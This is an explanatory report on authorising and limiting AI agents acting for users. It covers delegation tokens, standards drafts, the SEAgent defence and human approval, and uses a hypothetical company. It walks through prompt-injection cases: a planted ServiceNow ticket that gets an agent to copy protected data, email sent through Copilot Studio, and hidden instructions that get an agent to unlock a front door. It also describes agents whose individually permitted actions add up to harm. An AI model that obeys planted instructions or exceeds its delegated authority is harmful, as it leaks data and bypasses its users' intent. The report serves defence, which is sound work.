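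No single login suits all of Larkfield's work, so the company should choose one for each tool. The agent should open customer files with the login of the person asking. It could email manuals from its own account if Larkfield also replaced the general email tool with one that takes only a product number and an address and attaches the right manual. A visitor could still use that tool to send a stranger an unwanted manual, but could not use it to send a false recall notice.

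### Which attacks this would have stopped

| Attack | Whose authority the tool call carried | Would the requester's own login at the tool have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email sent through Copilot Studio's Connected Agents | The mailbox owner's | Yes, the attacker could have sent email only from their own mailbox |
| BodySnatcher, the impersonation attack on ServiceNow | An administrator's | Yes, if the tool had required a token from a real sign-in |
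| The comment that started the maintainers' agent in Google's repository | The triage agent's | Yes in principle, because a comment from the outsider's own account would not have counted as trusted |
| The planted ticket in ServiceNow | That of the administrator who asked about the ticket | No, the call already ran on that person's login |

The Copilot Studio demonstration is the clearest case where tool authentication would have worked, even with the connection left open. Zenity Labs puts it first in its list of precautions. It would have been less practical for Google's repository, where the triage agent started automatically when an outsider proposed a change. The agent would have needed that outsider's login for a job that ran in the background.

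To stop BodySnatcher, the tool would have had to require a token that the company's login service issues only after checking a password and a second factor. The attacker could not have obtained such a token in the administrator's name.

The call triggered by the planted ticket would have passed every check in the token table. The administrator had signed in to the right system, the session was current, and the administrator was allowed to read and change both tickets. But "on whose behalf" has two possible answers here, because the call used the administrator's account while a low-privileged user wrote the instruction that caused it. Tool-level authentication can establish whose account a call uses, but the tool receives nothing that would show who wrote the instruction.

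### Narrower tokens and a fresh sign-in

The administrator's access was broader than the task required, since summarising a ticket takes only permission to read. If the agents had held a read-only token, the records agent could not have copied the protected ticket into the new one, and the attacker would have found nothing there. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that an agent start with low-risk read access and request more when a task needs it.

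It would have worked against that ticket, but the protection can weaken in several ways. Scopes usually name a kind of action, such as updating tickets. If the administrator had also wanted the agent to add a note to the new ticket, the same scope would have covered both the note and the stolen text. MCP lets a server decide which permissions a call needs based on the call's details, so a server could require separate permission for protected tickets, but somebody would have to mark those tickets in advance.

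Asking for several permissions at once can also grant more than anyone intended. Jones and colleagues explain that a token request covers every requested scope at every requested service. Suppose an agent needs to read tickets and send email, and asks for "read" and "write" at both the ticket service and the mail service. If the login service agrees, the token carries four rights, including changing tickets and reading the mailbox, which the task doesn't need. Using two separate tokens, one to read tickets and one to send email, would avoid this.

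A token's access can also widen over time. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, when a call needs more access, the agent's software is supposed to request the new scope together with the ones it already had, so that earlier work doesn't break. An agent that needed to change one ticket in the morning may therefore still be able to change tickets in the afternoon, when it reads text written by a stranger. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a call needs, the software requests every scope the server lists.

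The other reply is that a sensitive action should require a fresh sign-in. Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow supports something close to this. If the next service requires a second factor, the login service withholds the token, and the service in the middle should pass the request back to the user. An administrator who had asked for a summary might have wondered why it required a second factor.

But a sign-in prompt asks people to prove who they are and may not show them what they are approving. The administrator was the right person and would have passed. The login service also prompts users when it issues a token, so a call that uses an existing token may not trigger a prompt. Companies also have reasons to reduce prompts. Microsoft describes several ways to spare users repeated requests to connect, including letting an administrator consent for everyone, but removing prompts gives users fewer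 chances to notice something odd.

Microsoft recommends human approval for high-risk operations. An approval request that described the action would have helped the administrator more than a fresh sign-in, because a message asking whether to copy a protected ticket into one that a low-privileged user can read would have been hard to miss. Approval alone failed in the BodySnatcher attack because the attacker was posing as the administrator and approved his own requests. A fresh sign-in would have stopped him, since he didn't have the administrator's second factor. For the few actions that could do serious damage, such as creating an administrator account, a company should require both approval and a fresh sign-in, and describe the action on the sign-in screen.

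## Limiting what a delegated request may do

Suppose Priya asks the support agent where one customer's kettle is, and the agents working on her request also open a neighbour's file. The records tool allows this because Priya may read both files, and the token correctly identifies her but doesn't specify what she asked for.

Larkfield could give the agents less authority than Priya has, so that they can't reach the second file. It could also check each call against rules that the model can't change, or make the agents ask a person first.

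### Passing on less authority at each step

When authority shrinks along a chain, each agent passes on no more than it received. If P₀ is what the user may do and Pₙ is what the nth agent may do for this request, then

Pₙ₊₁ ⊆ Pₙ

which means that every permission of the next agent is also a permission of the one before it. Suppose Priya's question goes from the support agent to the records agent, and then to a third agent that tracks parcels.

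| Who acts | Permissions for this request |
|---|---|
| Priya | Read and change every customer's file; track every parcel |
| Support agent | Read the file for this order; track its parcel |
| Records agent | Read the file for this order; track its parcel |
| Tracking agent | Track this parcel |

The last token in the chain would identify Priya as the user, the tracking agent as the one now acting for her, and the other two agents as earlier links. An investigator could then see that Priya did not look up the parcel herself.

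If somebody had planted an instruction in the customer's file to fetch the neighbour's address, the records tool would refuse the request, even though Priya's own account could open the neighbour's file. But the limit wouldn't stop the records agent from copying the customer's phone number into its message to the tracking agent, because it is allowed to read the number and has to send that agent a message.

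A website visitor starts with almost no permissions, so the help agent would have no email-sending permission to pass on. This protects Dana's mailbox only if the email tool enforces the permissions in the token. If the tool keeps using Dana's stored login, the request gains her permissions partway through the chain, and the narrow token makes no difference.

### Who sets the limits

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. An ID token, already used in many everyday logins, identifies the user. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its known limitations. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do and until when. A service can check all three before it grants access.

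South and colleagues suggest that the user describe an agent's limits in plain language, that a model turn the description into structured rules, and that the user check the result. They don't trust plain language alone, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They would start by limiting which files and services an agent can reach, since ordinary software can enforce that. Limits on tasks are harder to enforce, because a task like resolving a complaint is difficult to write as a list of operations. They leave open how reliably models would translate users' descriptions into rules.

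It also matters when the limits are set. If the support agent chose its permissions after reading a stranger's complaint, text in the complaint could influence the choice.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design meant to prevent any later setting from widening an agent's authority. A central registry signs an identity card for each agent that lists the most the agent may ever do. An agent can create a child agent for part of a task, but can give it only permissions the parent already has. The child's card can't outlast the parent's, the chain of agents has a maximum length, and cancelling the parent's card cancels those of all its descendants.

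When two existing agents work together, Zou and colleagues calculate what the caller may do in the session as

S(session) = S(policy) ∩ S(A) ∩ S(B)

where S(A) and S(B) are the most that each agent may do and S(policy) is what the called agent's owner allows. At Larkfield, the help agent may only search product pages, so sending email isn't in the overlap and a visitor couldn't reach Dana's mailbox. But the same visitor couldn't get a kettle manual either. To allow that, Larkfield would have to give the help agent permission to send email, which undoes part of the benefit of having specialised agents.

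InterSAGE is a design, and Zou and colleagues defer detailed proofs, speed tests and experience from real deployments to later publications. Its guarantees assume that nobody has compromised the registry or the software that holds the agents' keys.

### What the standards already cover

Under the finished standard for token exchange, a token can name the user and a nested list of the agents acting for that user, but a service that receives the token considers only the user and the current agent. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, points out that the names of earlier agents are history for auditors and do not limit what the current agent may do.

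In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose adding a signed record of each handover. Each record would state the permissions passed on, which must be equal to or narrower than those in the previous record. The login service could also pause a handover and ask the user to approve it, for example when an agent delegates to a partner for the first time. The proposal covers only straight chains, not cases where two paths meet at the same agent.

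A limit can also be lost when software converts it into a token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The company's policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the token only gives the agent permission to send mail. The mail service correctly accepts the token, and would also accept it if the agent sent the summary to Bob.

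*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that could preserve a limit like this, because they specify which tools an agent may call and which arguments it may pass to them. An agent could make a narrower token for the next agent without contacting the login service.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) takes a different approach for services within one company. Its token lasts for minutes at most and carries the user's identity, the purpose of the request and selected details of it. Services along the chain can detect any change to this information. They normally all receive the same token, so it preserves the original request but doesn't reduce each service's authority. A separate proposal to the IETF would adapt the method to agents by issuing a new token at each handover that still identifies the same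 user and original agent.

These proposals are at very different stages. Companies can already use token exchange, and Microsoft has its own version. Transaction Tokens has the agreement of its working group, which plans to submit it for final review in December 2026. *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) reported an open-source implementation in June. The proposal by Liu and colleagues has no such backing and expires on 8 December unless they renew it.

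Another working group has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which explains how to apply existing standards to agents and where those standards fall short. An IETF draft known informally as Cross-App Access would let a company's login service arrange one application's access to another.

Larkfield could therefore build Priya's chain today only by adding its own narrowing rules to token exchange, and it could not assume that a partner's agents follow them. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) notes that agent protocols treat these protections as optional, and that an A2A agent learns only who called it directly, not who started the chain.

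### Rules that run outside the model

A narrow token limits what an agent can reach, regardless of what the agent has just read. Software outside the model can take into account what the agent has read. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such controls because an attacker can't remove them by changing the text the model reads.

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues built to stop the privilege escalation they had defined, works this way. Before the system runs, somebody labels its parts:

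- **Tools** get five labels: whether they act on something local, external or physical; whether they read, write or execute; how sensitive the action is; whether their results are trusted or unfiltered; and whether those results are personal.
- **Agents** are either trusted or unfiltered, meaning that nobody has verified them.
- **Document stores** that agents search for background are trusted or unfiltered, and general or personal.

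While the agents work on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of who has passed information to whom. Before an agent calls a tool, SEAgent compares the path leading to that tool with a list of rules, starting with the most specific. Depending on the first rule that matches, SEAgent allows the call, denies it or asks the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

Ji and colleagues used four rules in their tests:

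| If the path includes | SEAgent denies |
|---|---|
| An outside tool with unfiltered results | Changes or commands of moderate or high sensitivity |
| A tool that returned highly sensitive personal data | Sending email |
| An unfiltered document store | Any tool call above low sensitivity |
| An unfiltered agent | Any tool call above low sensitivity |

In their earlier example, a search agent with hidden instructions asked a lock agent to unlock the front door. SEAgent blocked the call because its graph showed a path from the unfiltered search agent, through the lock agent, to the highly sensitive tool that opens the door. This decision did not depend on the message's wording, so rewording it would not have helped the attacker.

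#### Results against planted instructions

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent mainly on two public collections of attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. They compared it with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart and checks calls against a plan.

| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in tool results (AgentDojo) | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
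| Harmful actions through tool results (InjecAgent) | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| Theft of data through tool results (InjecAgent) | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Instructions planted in a document store (extended InjecAgent) | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |

The percentages are attack success rates. Where the table gives a range, the rate varied with the kind of harm and, for IsolateGPT, also with where the planted text entered.

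These excellent results depend on correct labels and on rules that cover the attack. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. The email rule also suits InjecAgent particularly well, because all its data-theft attacks send the data by email. An attacker who knew the rules would look for a mislabelled tool or a route that no rule covers. The defence against confused deputies has less evidence behind it, because the researchers had no large test set for it and worked through the front-door case instead.

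SEAgent's defence against an attack like AppOmni's planted ticket in ServiceNow depends on how tools are labelled. If Larkfield labelled its ticket tool as local, because the tickets are in its own database, none of the four rules would stop an agent from copying a protected ticket into a stranger's ticket. If Larkfield labelled the tool as external and unfiltered, SEAgent would block the copying, as long as Larkfield had also rated updating a ticket as at least moderately sensitive. But SEAgent would then also block every other update made after an agent read a ticket, including updates that staff want.

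The same difficulty appears in a test that Ji and colleagues ran on CaMeL, another defence. CaMeL fixes the order of tool calls from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any outside text. In the test, a homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the house and said her ID was in a recent message. An attacker's message substituted a different ID, so the agent followed the planned steps but gave access to the wrong person. SEAgent's first rule could block this attack, but it would also block the homeowner's legitimate request if the messages count as unfiltered outside text.

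#### The cost in failed tasks and delay

SEAgent did little harm to ordinary work in the simplest test, where a single agent received each task as one request. The share of correct tool calls rose from 70% without a defence to 75% with SEAgent in tasks that needed one tool, fell from 79% to 71% in tasks that needed two, and rose from 63% to 68% in tasks that needed three or more. The changes go both ways, so they are probably mostly due to chance.

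SEAgent wrongly blocked two legitimate tasks, 5.13% of those with three or more tools. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as unfiltered, before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use, but anybody can edit it, so that label would again expose the agent to the attacks the rule was meant to prevent.

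SEAgent loses more performance when it carries information from one request to the next. It clears its graph and the agents' working text after each request, so that an old web search doesn't block an unrelated task later. A language model then selects the earlier messages that the new request needs, and SEAgent restores their links in the graph. With this memory in use, average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the undefended agent. For tasks with two tools, correctness fell from 74% to 50%, and the average time rose from 1.8 to 5.6 seconds. Ji and colleagues describe the overall loss as modest, but it could be larger for a company whose tasks mostly need two tools.

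The memory causes the delay, since checking the rules took only three to six milliseconds. According to Ji and colleagues, the memory adds a largely fixed delay, which matters a lot in this test's short conversations but much less in longer ones.

The researchers also tested groups of agents on travel and mortgage tasks. With SEAgent, the groups met 74% of their travel goals, compared with 72% without it, and 63% of their mortgage goals, compared with 52%. A language model simulated the tools, so the researchers didn't label them or enforce any rules. The gain therefore probably comes from the memory, and it is still unknown how often the rules would block legitimate work between agents.

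### Asking a person before a sensitive call

A rule can require the user's approval when a flat refusal would block too much. ServiceNow offers a similar setting for each tool, called supervised mode, in which the agent proposes an action and the user reviews it before it runs. AppOmni recommends this mode for any tool that changes records or sends email.

One ServiceNow setting can cancel this protection. If an administrator turns it on, any agent with at least one unsupervised tool runs all its tools unsupervised, even those set to supervised. It is off by default, but an auditor who checks only each tool's setting could miss it.

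#### What the approver needs to see

In AppOmni's test, the administrator would have learned very little from a request to "update a ticket", because updating tickets is routine. To see a reason to refuse, the administrator had to know which text the agent would copy, who could read it afterwards, and that the instruction came from a ticket rather than the administrator's own request. SEAgent's prompts cover the instruction's source by including the path that the information took and a short description of the rule.

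Zhou and Zhang would also show the user what extra access the request grants and whether the agent could do the job with less. A prompt that describes only the agent's plan makes every permission in it look necessary. Priya might refuse to send a customer's records to an outside analysis service if she knew the agent could process them on Larkfield's own computers.

The description that the user sees before approving a call has to come from the call itself. If the model writes it, an attacker who has influenced the model may also be able to influence the description. The call must also stay the same after approval. Zhou and Zhang describe a method in which separate software holds the login and carries out only the operation that the user approved, so the agent can't get approval for one email and send another.

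#### When people stop reading

People may approve requests without reading them if they see too many. South and colleagues call this "prompt fatigue", and the Frontier Model Forum warns that passive clicking can create an "illusion of oversight". Neither reports how often people approve requests unread, so the evidence cited here for approval fatigue with agents is expert judgement.

The concern is still plausible. According to Lotfi and colleagues, one agent may make thousands of tool calls while a human operator reviews only a handful of decisions. If an agent made 2,000 calls in a day and each took ten seconds to review, approving them all would take more than five and a half hours. Several agents working at once would add to that time, and the reviewer would also have to track which request belonged to which task.

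Companies can ask people for approval less often. South and colleagues suggest letting fixed rules handle common cases and keeping prompts for rare or sensitive ones. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping the calls that carry out one decision under one approval, and reusing that approval while its conditions still hold. For example, if Priya has agreed to refund an order, the agent needn't ask her again before opening the order, making the payment or recording it.

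Reusing approvals is also risky. SEAgent lets a user choose "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception that overrides the general rules. An administrator who chooses it after a legitimate ticket update might also be approving a later one planted by a stranger. An exception that expires when the task ends would be safer.

Even a careful approver may not notice the harm in a series of requests that each look reasonable.

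### Permitted calls that add up to harm

Suppose a manager lets an agent buy one replacement coffee machine for the office. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the office gets two machines. Zhou and Zhang use a case like this to show that authority can grow even if every token is correct. The chain satisfies Pₙ₊₁ ⊆ Pₙ, meaning that each agent has no more permission than the agent that called it. This condition applies to each agent separately and does not limit what the agents do in total.

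Lotfi and colleagues give two examples with more at stake. In one, an agent that manages a 5G phone network repeatedly lowers the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Each change passes its own check, but together the changes prevent that part from recovering within the required time. In the other, a hospital's agent speeds up several discharges. Each has a good reason, but together they break a rule about how long patients should stay under observation. Neither case involves an attacker, so a defence against planted text would not detect either one.

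Lotfi and colleagues conclude that a company has to judge the whole sequence of actions. SEAgent already does this to a limited extent, because its rules apply to the path that leads to a call. Its email rule, for example, applies only when an agent reads personal data and then sends email. Other monitors that Zhou and Zhang describe check the order of calls or keep a budget. But SEAgent normally starts a new graph for each request, and the hospital's discharges might be spread over a week.

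Judging a longer sequence requires rules about which sequences are acceptable. Engineers can write these rules by hand, but they must anticipate the harmful combinations. Language models can help turn a hospital's written standards into rules that software can enforce, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee the result is complete or faithful to the original. They also say that most tests for agents include no concrete policy, which makes it hard to measure whether a monitor works. They set out a research problem without offering a tested solution.

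A monitor also needs a record of all the relevant actions. Larkfield could collect its own agents' tool calls, but a delivery company's agent may keep its calls private, and A2A doesn't require it to share them. Even with a full record, the monitor may act too late. Stopping the last discharge doesn't undo the earlier ones, and nobody can recall an email once it has arrived.

Simple totals are easier to enforce than general rules about harm. Suppose Larkfield allows at most £100 in refunds per order, and two agents each try to refund £60 on the same order. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before it acts. The first agent reserves £60, which leaves £40, so the second agent's refund fails. Checking the balance and reserving the money have to happen as one step, or both agents could see £100 available and go ahead.

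The first agent may then get no reply from the payment service. The refund may or may not have gone through, so Larkfield should keep the £60 reserved until the service confirms what happened. If the agent tries again, it should send the same reference number so that the service can recognise the repeat. Ordinary software repeats the identical request, but Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may change its plan after a failure. It might send the customer a £60 voucher through a different tool, and a record that counts only refunds would miss it.
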